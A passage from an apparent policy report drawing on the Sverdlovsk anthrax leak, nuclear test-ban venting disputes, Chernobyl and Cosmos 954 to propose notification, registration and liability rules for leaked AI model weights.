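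American officials were coming to believe that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who reviewed their intelligence, was sceptical. The intelligence consisted mostly of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, according to the National Security Archive, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Even after the 1988 visit, Meselson and several colleagues thought the Soviet account plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

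By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was president of Russia. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of the Russian committee on biological disarmament later doubted that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

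### Following the wind

Meselson's team went to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Without the hospital records, they reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. The Russian government had a list of 68 dead, drawn up from KGB files to compensate their families. Pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies. The team also read gravestones and interviewed survivors and relatives. It removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. It also identified 11 survivors.

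The researchers worked out where the victims had been in the daytime during the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, including some survivors. Sixty of them had probably been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from the military laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

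Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere helped date the release. They had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, starting on Monday 2 April, and had gone home each evening. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday, and it blew in that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of April. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

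The cases followed the path of the wind, which is strong evidence against the contaminated meat story. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. But the study could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or why the anthrax escaped. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped, too little to show whether the laboratory was making weapons. Officials there said in the early 1990s that they had been developing a better vaccine. Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* instead describes a spore production plant with a faulty filter, based partly on the account of Ken Alibek, a former Soviet scientist.

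An immediate warning could have saved many of the victims. The most common interval between exposure and illness was nine or ten days, and the longest among the fatal cases was 43 days. The earliest death the team could date came on 8 April, six days after the release. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed part of the city, and doctors could have started them on antibiotics before most of the victims fell ill. This assumes the laboratory's staff noticed the release at once, which nobody has shown. But even a warning on 5 or 6 April would have given doctors several days' head start.

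### An accident inside a breach

The release and the programme behind it raise separate legal questions. Under Article I of the Convention, states may never develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The covert Soviet weapons programme breached this rule from the day the Convention took effect in March 1975, and would have done so even if nothing had escaped.

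The release itself probably broke no international obligation. The Convention requires safety precautions when states destroy old weapons, but it has no rule on how securely a laboratory must contain its germs. The international health rules of the time covered only four diseases, and anthrax was not one of them. All the known victims were on Soviet territory, so no other state could claim to have been harmed.

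Compound 19 was part of a weapons programme, so any honest report of the accident would have exposed the Soviet Union's breach of the Convention and led to questions about why the army was handling airborne anthrax and how much of it there was. Every other member of the Convention could then have demanded that the programme stop, even though none of their citizens had died in the accident. If Compound 19 had been only a vaccine laboratory, the Soviet government could have admitted the accident with some embarrassment.

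The same problem would arise under an AI agreement. If an army laboratory secretly trained a model that the agreement forbids and somebody stole it, a useful warning would have to describe what the model could do, which would amount to confessing to the violation. If a thief instead copied a deceptive model that a permitted facility had declared, other governments would already know about the model, and the licensing state's report would tell them only that the facility's security had failed.

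Tougher penalties for late notice would have little effect on the second government, because it already faces a much larger penalty for the model itself. A promise of immunity might persuade it to report, but other governments would reasonably object that a state could then build forbidden models and escape punishment by reporting any leak. They might also suspect that a reported theft was a gift to an ally. A more modest option is to let a state warn hospitals and banks about a method of attack without saying where the model came from. This would spare some victims, but the breach would remain hidden.

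If a permitted facility had trained a model beyond the limits of its licence, its managers might hide this by reporting the theft of a weaker model. Defenders would then prepare for the wrong attacks. Other governments can therefore trust a leak notice only as far as they can check what the facility held before the leak.

### The annual returns

In 1986, while Sverdlovsk was still in dispute, the Convention's members agreed to annual exchanges of information, called confidence-building measures, to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), the members extended these measures in 1991 and revised them in 2011. The exchanges now use six forms, labelled A to G without D, which the members abolished in 2011.

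| Form | Subject | What a state reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories and defence programmes | Its highest-containment laboratories, with their location, size, funding and work; its biological defence programmes and their sites |
| B | Unusual outbreaks | The place, suspected source, numbers of cases and deaths, and measures taken |
| C | Publication | How it encourages scientists to publish their research |
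| E | Law | Its laws and regulations on biological weapons and on trade in dangerous germs |
| F | Past programmes | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 |
| G | Vaccines | Plants that make vaccines for people |

Forms A and B matter most for leaks. An outbreak belongs on form B if it departs from the normal pattern, for example in the type of disease or its location. The instructions particularly emphasize unexplained outbreaks and those near a laboratory listed on form A. Sverdlovsk would have been an obvious case for both forms if they had existed in 1979.

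Submitting a return can take very little effort. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* begin with a sheet on which a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The obligation to submit returns is also only political, because the members agreed to it at review conferences and never wrote it into the treaty. A state that sends nothing can expect reminders and some criticism, but another state would struggle to base a claim for reparation on the omission.

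The deadline is 15 April, and each return covers the previous calendar year. A record 113 states submitted returns in 2024, about 60% of the members. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had done so for that year. Daniel Feakes, head of the Convention's support unit, told a meeting that only 67 states, or 35%, had met the April 2025 deadline and that 35 had never submitted a return, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Both figures had improved since 2020, when 39 states met the deadline and 62 had never submitted one.

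Few people read the returns. In 2025 about 65% of them were open only to other member states. At a workshop in late 2024, Feakes's support unit asked some 60 national officials whether they looked at other countries' returns. 7% said they did so regularly, and 59% said they hardly ever or never did. The unit has four staff and publishes statistics on how many states take part, but does not analyse what they declare. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also lists the lack of analysis as a weakness of the system, along with low participation and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate.

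### Too late for a warning

A state that files its return on time reports an event on 31 December three and a half months later, and an event on 1 January fifteen and a half months later. A return covering the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have been due on 15 April 1980, 379 days after the release and four weeks after the American accusation.

The instructions for form B ask a state to send a first report promptly after it learns of an unusual outbreak. A health ministry facing an emergency will sensibly give priority to the World Health Organization, which it must normally notify within about three days and which has staff to respond. Neither form would lead a state to report a missing vial if nobody fell ill.

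The returns are also a poor way to catch a state that lies. At the same 2025 meeting, Russia's delegate said the country had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. The Soviet Union was therefore submitting returns while its covert weapons programme was running. Russia did not use form F to acknowledge past offensive work until 1992, after the change of government. Feakes told the delegates the measures were never designed to assess compliance.

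### A record made before the leak

Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are useful after a leak mainly because they commit a state to a description of its laboratories before it knows what will go wrong. Suppose anthrax breaks out beside a laboratory that a state has declared for ten years as a site for anthrax vaccine research. Other governments can compare the strain and the scale of the outbreak with the declared work. If they match, an ordinary laboratory accident is a reasonable explanation. If the state never declared the nearest high-containment laboratory, it has to explain why.

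When officials at Compound 19 described their work as vaccine research in the early 1990s, there was no declaration from before the leak to check this against. An earlier declaration would have put the cover story on record early, with details that inspectors or defectors could have tested later. It would not have proved that the officials were telling the truth, since a weapons programme can hide behind a vaccine laboratory.

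A register of hazardous AI models could be more precise. For each model, the facility could record its purpose, its known dangerous abilities and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If an exact copy appeared online, anyone with the register could identify it in minutes. At Pirbright, by contrast, genetic sequencing never settled which of two neighbouring tenants had released the virus. Any change to the file, such as retraining or compressing the model, would produce a different hash. Investigators would then have to compare the weights themselves, and the licensing state would have to give them access to the original.

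Thieves could also use such a register to find the most dangerous models. The Convention's choice between public and restricted returns is one way to handle this risk. An AI agreement could give all members the facility names and the hashes, but let only a small inspection body see the model descriptions. Governments might be less reassured by relying on that body than by reading everything themselves.

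The Convention's yearly updates would be too slow for laboratories that may train several hazardous models in a few months, so each model should go on the register before the facility starts work with it. Registration should also be a legal duty and a condition of the licence. Keeping an unregistered model would then be a breach in itself, and other states would not have to prove what it was for. Many of the officials who prepare the Convention's returns have no legal power to demand information from other parts of their own government, whereas an AI regulator could refuse a licence to a facility that withheld information.

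CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out that longer declaration forms might reduce the number of returns, while simpler ones might make the information less valuable. This is a serious problem when 189 states must fill in the same forms and many of them have little to declare. It should matter less for an AI agreement if only a few states license facilities.

### Consultations under Article V

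When one state doubts another's explanation, Article V of the Convention obliges them to consult and cooperate, either directly or through a meeting open to all members. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union directly about Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and the United States had no right to send anyone to check. Article VI allows states to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation there.

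In 1991 the members added deadlines to the consultation procedure. If a state requests a formal meeting, an informal one should take place within 30 days and the formal one within 60. States have used it twice:

- In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect from an aircraft. The United States denied it, and the members could not reach a definite conclusion.
- In 2022 Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported. The meeting ended without consensus. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

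Meetings that decide by consensus are unlikely to find against a participating state. They can still make the accused state answer in public and put documents on the record, which is more than the United States obtained in 1980. After a model leak, 60 days would be far too long to wait to learn what the model could do. Consultations would be better suited to the later dispute over whether the facility had declared the model honestly.

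### The talks in 2026

Members have been trying for decades to add stronger checks. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol collapsed in 2001, and verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group. That group also decides by consensus. The members' annual meeting in December 2025 was due to last three days but ended on the first. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke about the deadlock and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

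The working group made more progress in its August 2026 session. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had provisionally settled the whole section on confidence-building measures. The agreed passages are not binding until the group adopts the full report, so one objection could still undo them. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in earlier sessions, but in August the United States also held up several passages.

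For leaks, verification remains the hardest issue. Delegates have mostly agreed on what a new working group should discuss, but not on whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. The present group's last session is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report would then go to a review conference in 2027, 48 years after the anthrax escaped. If everything goes well, the outcome will be better voluntary declarations and another round of talks about inspections.

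## Underground nuclear tests that leaked under the test-ban treaties

Unlike the Soviet anthrax at Sverdlovsk, debris from underground nuclear tests was subject to a treaty rule requiring containment. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing state's borders. Debris escaped repeatedly over the next quarter of a century, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide whether to call each escape a breach.

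### What the 1963 treaty forbade

Article I of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" certain nuclear explosions, including any underground explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state where it takes place.

This is an obligation of result, because breach depends only on where the debris ends up. A state would be in breach if debris crossed its border, even if it had dug a deep shaft and sealed it well. Carelessness alone would not be a breach if the wind kept the debris inside the border. The promise not to carry out such an explosion leaves little room to read the clause as a duty of care, although the word "prevent" alone might suggest one. The clause also covers every place under a state's jurisdiction or control,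 so a government could not escape it by leaving the explosion to a private company.

The treaty set no threshold for how much debris counted, and American officials disagreed about this within months. Johnson's 1964 *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* describes the dispute. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives and could hardly do so without releasing some radioactivity. It argued that debris was not "present" abroad if the concentration was far below the health limits. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that nothing in the text allowed small amounts.

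The agency's reading was more faithful to the wording, but the Commission's was more practical because instruments can detect traces that harm nobody. Johnson left the question open but noted that the United States could use the Commission's argument if the Soviet Union ever complained about an accident. The United States had nearly needed that argument that March, when a small test called Pike partly vented, releasing radioactive material at the surface. President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser told him that measurable debris might have crossed into Mexico.

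### Chagan and Baneberry

On 15 January 1965 a Soviet test in Kazakhstan vented radioactive material, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that American instruments had detected the release. The amounts were too small to expose anyone measurably, but the State Department asked Moscow for information. A week later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained about an American experiment that ran a reactor until it destroyed itself. According to the notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, he suggested that both events "may have been accidents".

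Warner (1965) recorded in *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* that Senator Bourke Hickenlooper thought the Soviet test was a deliberate violation. He was closer to the truth than Dobrynin, because the Soviet Union had set off the device, now known as Chagan, to blast out a crater for a reservoir, which was bound to cause a release. If debris had crossed the border, the test violated the treaty whether or not the release was deliberate.

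The worst American case was Baneberry, a 10-kiloton device that the Atomic Energy Commission exploded 278 metres under the Nevada desert on 18 December 1970. The shock opened a fissure, through which radioactive gas and debris escaped (Terhune, Glenn and colleagues, 1979). The venting lasted 24 hours and released 6.7 million curies (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second), according to The Colorado Coalition's *one nuclear test that poisoned and killed* (2019). That is about two-thirds of what a one-kiloton explosion above ground would release. The release included 80,000 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, according to Atomic Archive's *Baneberry*. The leak exposed 86 workers to radiation.

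Debris from the Baneberry test probably reached Canada. Keeny's *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* (1971) reported that American officials had traced it as far as the border in Minnesota. Canadian officials had detected fresh debris on their side and thought it probably came from Baneberry, though their readings were inconclusive. They raised the matter quietly and said Canada would neither protest formally nor regard the event as a violation. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) treats the crossing as fact.

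If so, the United States breached the treaty on its plain words, whatever Canada called it. Canada's restraint is understandable because it was an ally and the Americans had found no danger to health. Under the rule, Canada also avoided a difficult argument about fault. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of Gregory van der Vink's 1989 report for the US Congress, says the exact cause of the venting remained unknown. Investigators first blamed undetected groundwater, then a combination of wet clay, a buried face of hard rock and a nearby geological fault. Under a duty of due diligence, Canada would have had to show which of these the testers should have foreseen.

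The Commission suspended testing while it reviewed its precautions. According to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, American underground tests released 25.3 million curies before Baneberry and only 54,000 between Baneberry and the 1989 report. Strict containment was evidently achievable. But the treaty had already been in force for seven years when Baneberry vented, so the accident probably did more than the treaty to improve containment.

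### Private complaints and standard answers

Washington and Moscow mostly argued about ventings in private. The National Security Archive found a State Department document that described a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them. Washington valued the agreement more than Moscow did, because publicity could turn people against nuclear testing in general.

American complaints about Soviet ventings became routine. *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State* reproduces a note that an American official gave the Soviet embassy in March 1974 about two tests from the previous autumn. The note objected that ventings continued "year after year" and asked for information. The Soviet government replied that its authorities were taking the necessary measures. When the State Department complained about two more tests in January 1975, it added that American experience showed proper precautions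 could keep debris from crossing borders. The Soviet government gave much the same answer.

This time the Americans did not accept it. The State Department's *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State* records that in June 1975 they told the Soviet embassy that taking measures was not enough, and that they expected the Soviet government to "succeed in fulfilling these requirements". This is the clearest sign that the United States read the clause as an obligation of result. The Soviets replied that they had nothing to add. In December the State Department complained about three more tests, bringing the number it had complained about since 1963 to 22.

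The State Department's *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State* (1976) contains the Soviet reply of April 1976. The Soviet government denied any violation and said its testers had observed all the conditions needed to keep radioactive particles inside the country. It also accused the United States of letting radioactive products from two tests in January and February 1976 drift abroad. The reply paraphrased the treaty as a ban on causing "fallout" abroad, which is arguably narrower than "debris" because a gas can cross a border without falling on anything. An AI agreement in several languages would need to define a leak precisely enough to avoid a similar argument.

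Neither government claimed in these exchanges that an accidental venting was lawful, but the Americans avoided the word "violation" and called the Soviet ventings "inconsistent with" the treaty. This wording was diplomatic, at a time when both governments wanted further arms agreements and had leaks of their own to explain. It had no legal effect, because under Article 12 of the 2001 Articles a state breaches an obligation whenever its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires.

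The restraint ended under President Reagan. In December 1985 he reported to Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the 1963 treaty, and repeated the finding in a March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987). That month the State Department said publicly that debris from a new Soviet test had crossed the border in violation of the treaty (Papers Past, *Soviet N-test attacked*). In May the Soviet government formally accused the United States of violating the treaty with tests in February and March (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*).

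The rule had not changed since 1963, and the evidence was much the same kind as in 1975. Relations between the two governments had changed, and so had their willingness to call a leak a violation publicly. The accusations do not seem to have led to any reparation, and both countries went on testing. An obligation of result makes a breach easier to establish, but it does not ensure that any state will pursue the claim. If only two or three states license AI facilities, each may overlook the others' leaks, hoping they will overlook its own.

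### The margin in the 1974 treaty

The two governments dealt more openly with tests that accidentally exceeded the permitted yield. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That October, they agreed orally not to treat one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year as violations, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. A breach, which here meant only a test above the limit, would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

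They needed this margin because a designer cannot predict exactly how much of a bomb's nuclear fuel will react before the device blows itself apart. If actual yields vary around the design yield with a standard deviation of 10%, a state that designs every large test for the 150-kiloton limit will exceed it about half the time. To reduce that to one test in twenty, it would have to design for about 129 kilotons. Without a tolerance, each state would have had to design its tests below the limit or accept occasional accidental violations.

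The other side also had to measure a test's yield from far away, using the shock waves it sent through the earth. The State Department had noted in an earlier assessment that these waves vary with the rock they pass through, and had warned that an intentional violation might be hard to prove. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like a 300-kiloton one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* gave a range of 320 to 640 kilotons for a single Soviet test in September 1980. The understanding mentioned only that yields were hard to predict, but they were also hard to measure, which made it just as difficult to tell an innocent excess from cheating.

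Some American officials disliked the arrangement. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* (1976) called it "too loose" and argued for tighter criteria that the Soviet Union should formally accept. The White House kept the arrangement. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* instructed the American ambassador not to say how large an excess might be permissible. The United States would instead review each excess to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to evade the treaty.

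Leaving "slight" undefined was useful because any number would have become the new limit. But the same memorandum confirmed that the United States would design its tests for yields as high as the 150-kiloton limit. A state that designs tests this way is planning to use the tolerance for slight excesses, even if it never intends any particular test to exceed the limit.

Consultations were also of limited use without shared data. In August 1976, at a dinner in Moscow, an American diplomat asked a Soviet official about two tests that had reportedly exceeded the limit. The official replied that a forthcoming press statement would flatly deny that they had, according to the State Department's *Telegram 12672 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. The two countries later measured explosions together at each other's test sites, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after they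 had agreed on better verification.

### What an AI agreement could tolerate

A test of 160 kilotons is not much more dangerous than one of 150, and it is over in a moment. But one copy of a leaked model is enough for other people to make thousands, so no completed leak of a hazardous research model is "slight" in the sense of the 1974 understanding. If an agreement tolerated two leaks a year, a state could also give a model to an ally and report it as one of the two.

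The rule in the 1963 test-ban treaty is a better starting point for leaks that have already happened, but an AI agreement should define a leak as a model leaving authorised custody rather than leaving a state's territory. Criminals in the licensing state's capital could use a stolen copy to attack hospitals abroad without sending the copy across a border.

Some tolerance could still make sense for near misses and brief exposures that the facility contains. For example, an engineer might put a model on a server open to the internet and remove it five minutes later, or send an encrypted copy to the wrong address while the key stays in the facility. Treating such incidents as breaches would give the state a reason to hide them, even though nobody outside had obtained a usable model.

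Some exposures can be measured. At one gigabit per second, an outsider could copy at most 37.5 gigabytes in five minutes, about a quarter of a 140-gigabyte model. That part would probably be useless by itself, but a thief could copy the whole file over four such exposures. The tolerance should therefore apply to each model's total exposure across all incidents.

Evidence would be harder to obtain than it was for nuclear tests. The United States could collect Soviet debris outside the Soviet Union, whereas the only proof that nobody downloaded a model may be the facility's own logs. A state relying on the tolerance should have to show those logs to the other parties or to an inspection body. If the logs were missing or altered, the state should have to treat the incident as a leak.

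Any allowance could invite carelessness, as the American decision to design tests for the full 150 kilotons suggests. The temptation would be weaker for AI facilities, which gain nothing from a leak itself, although they do save money by neglecting security. Reviewing every excess for a pattern, as Scowcroft did, would help. A first mistaken upload could be excused as an accident, but a second from the same unrepaired server should not be, even if it fell within the annual allowance.

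## Chernobyl and Cosmos 954

The United States and the Soviet Union do not seem to have paid each other for debris from their underground tests. But in 1981 the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after its satellite Cosmos 954 scattered pieces of a nuclear reactor over the Canadian north. Five years later a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, contaminated much of Europe, and no government made the Soviet Union pay for it. Chernobyl did vastly more damage, and nobody doubted where the radiation had come from. Canada, however, had a treaty that covered falling satellites, and it could add up its costs.

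### From the explosion to the announcement

The Chernobyl reactor exploded during an experiment on how it would behave in a power cut. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* recounts that the operators had switched off the emergency cooling system, against Soviet safety rules. Two days later a worker at a Swedish nuclear power plant set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes checked their own plant, then found high readings across the country. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the contamination in Sweden was the first sign of the accident outside the Soviet Union.

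| Event | Moscow time | Hours since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor explodes | Saturday 26 April 1986, 1.23 a.m. | 0 |
| A worker sets off the alarm in Sweden | Monday 28 April, about 9 a.m. | about 56 |
| Soviet television announces the accident | Monday 28 April, about 9 p.m. | about 68 |

The Soviet government first denied an accident, then admitted it six hours later without giving details, according to an account published by Stichting Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. It had already evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on Sunday afternoon, so it knew the accident was serious well before Sweden did. A warning on Saturday would have given other governments time to keep dairy cows off fresh grass and hand out iodine tablets before the cloud arrived.

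US Secretary of State George Shultz said that international law required states to report such accidents promptly. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, law professor Edith Brown Weiss derived the same duty from the Corfu Channel case. The 1985 guidelines on reportable events from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were only recommendations.

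### The Convention on Early Notification

Governments then negotiated a binding duty in four months. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty covers private as well as public facilities and applies regardless of fault. Because a likely release is enough, a government should not wait for its neighbours to detect the radiation. But the Convention sets no radiation level at which an accident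 becomes significant, and the state where it happened makes the first judgement.

That state must notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected "forthwith", a word with no number of hours attached. The notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send whatever it knows about:

- the facility and the cause;
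- the amount, composition and height of the release;
- the weather and the results of monitoring;
- the protective measures taken outside the site;
- how the release is likely to develop.

It must also keep this information up to date and, as far as is reasonably practicable, promptly answer questions from affected states. The IAEA forwards the first notice to all the parties and to its own members.

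Much of this would suit leaked weights, especially the rule that a state reports the information it has and adds the rest later. But an AI agreement would have to widen the list of recipients to every party, because a copied file can reach any country.

The Convention treats military accidents unevenly. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including one in a submarine, but it doesn't list accidents with nuclear weapons, which states only "may" report. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the lawyer Berthold Moser attributed this gap to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their weapons. According to another chapter, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states have since promised to report all accidents, implicitly including those at military facilities. An AI agreement could hardly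 rely on such promises for army laboratories, since armies may well hold some of the most dangerous models.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of which are international organisations. The parties include the United States, Russia and China but not North Korea, which has reactors and nuclear weapons. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan joined in 2025. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Uzbekistan opted out of compulsory arbitration and the International Court of Justice, as the Convention allows.

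There seems to be no well-documented case of a state formally giving notice under the Convention's main duty. One reason is that few accidents since 1986 have threatened other countries. Some events have also fallen outside the Convention's strict scope, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA acknowledge. The Convention has been more useful as the basis for a standing system, with round-the-clock contact points, an emergency centre at the IAEA and regular exercises. In June 2022 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that everything the agency had done to inform the world about Ukraine's nuclear plants during the war had gone through this framework, according to an IAEA text reposted by FluTrackers (2022).

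The trigger's weakness became clear in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none reported one. Later research pointed to a reprocessing plant in Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there. Because the levels abroad were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the release did not require notice. A government could similarly call a leaked model too weak to matter abroad. Any leak of a registered model should therefore trigger notice, whether or not the licensing state considers the model dangerous.

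### Why no state claimed for Chernobyl

Italian farmers put their losses from Chernobyl at $3.3 million a day in May 1986, and the West German government thought its damage might run into billions, according to Malone. An Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union for $730, and the state of Oregon said it would send a $73,000 bill for testing its air, water and vegetables. West Germany demanded that the Soviet Union pay its farmers, but no government brought a formal claim.

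No treaty gave the states affected by Chernobyl an easy claim against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had joined none of the conventions that make reactor operators pay for accidents. It was a party to a 1979 convention on air pollution across borders, but a footnote to that treaty says it contains no rule on state liability for damage. The Convention on Early Notification did not yet exist, and it has no provision on compensation. Even if it had been in force, a claim for late notice would have covered only the harm that an earlier warning could have prevented.

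The remaining basis for a claim was customary law. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal required serious harm, proven by clear and convincing evidence. Lawyers disagreed about whether the same principle required a state to pay for a nuclear accident even if it was not at fault, and Malone thought this the weakest of the available theories.

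A claim based on fault would have been stronger. The Soviet state ran the plant, so attribution was simple, and the Soviet government blamed the operators. But no court could hear the claim, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Trail Smelter tribunal had been able to hear the United States' claim against Canada only because the two countries had made a special agreement.

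The damage was also hard to count. Much of it came from precautions, as it did for the sheep farmers after Pirbright. The European Community's ban on Polish food cost Poland a million dollars in May alone, but the Soviet Union could have replied that the Community had chosen to impose the ban. Illnesses were even harder to count, since examining a cancer that appears twenty years later does not reveal its cause.

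Some governments had reasons not to claim compensation. The British agriculture minister said that Britain was considering a claim but worried about the precedent, because Scandinavian countries could then have claimed for acid rain from British power stations. Any country with reactors had a similar reason for caution, since it might later face claims over an accident of its own.

After a leak, states with advanced AI laboratories would be in the position Britain was in after Chernobyl. They would probably suffer some of the largest losses, because their economies depend heavily on computers, but a successful claim could later be used as a precedent against them. States without such laboratories could claim more freely, though they might depend on the licensing state for access to AI.

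### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite that tracked ships by radar. Pietkiewicz (2023), in *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*, explains that the radar needed a lot of power and a low orbit, where the thin air would have dragged on large solar panels. The designers therefore gave the satellite a small reactor. At the end of the satellite's life, a rocket was supposed to push the reactor into a higher orbit, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the reactor was supposed to burn up in the atmosphere.

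The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 and lost control of it at the end of October. The rocket meant to move its reactor to a higher orbit never did so. American officials, who were tracking the satellite, asked Moscow for details on 12 and 17 January 1978 and got brief, reassuring answers. On 18 January they warned Canada and other friendly governments, which agreed not to tell the public.

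On 24 January the satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris along a 600-kilometre strip, mostly in the Northwest Territories. Canadian and American teams searched through the Arctic winter and by the end of March had collected about 65 kilograms of radioactive material, including some pieces radioactive enough to kill.

Canada complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it. The Soviet ambassador replied later that day that his government had expected any surviving parts to come down near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that only insignificant local pollution was possible. He offered to send specialists, but Canada wanted answers to its questions about the reactor instead. According to Pietkiewicz, the Soviet Union first replied officially in writing on 20 February, expressing regret that the search had gone ahead without Soviet experts.

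If the Convention on Early Notification had been in force, it would also have covered the reactor on Cosmos 954. The Soviet Union would have struggled to decide whom to warn, because the satellite passed over most of the inhabited world.

### Absolute liability and the Canadian bill

Canada relied mainly on the Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, usually called the Liability Convention, which both countries had joined. It took effect on 1 September 1972, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Convention on the international liability for damage caused by space objects* (1972). Its rule depends on where the damage occurs:

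- On the ground, or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. It must pay however careful it was, unless the claimant caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose.
- In space, if one state's satellite damages another's, the launching state pays only if it or someone it answers for was at fault.

The distinction is reasonable, because anyone who puts a satellite in orbit accepts some risk of collision, while people on the ground have no say and can do little to protect themselves. The term "launching state" is also broad, covering any state that launches an object, pays for the launch, or has its territory or facility used for it.

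Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the first anniversary of the crash. The Liability Convention generally gives states a year to present a claim. The full text, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), lists the search costs to the cent.

| Phase of the search | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
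|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

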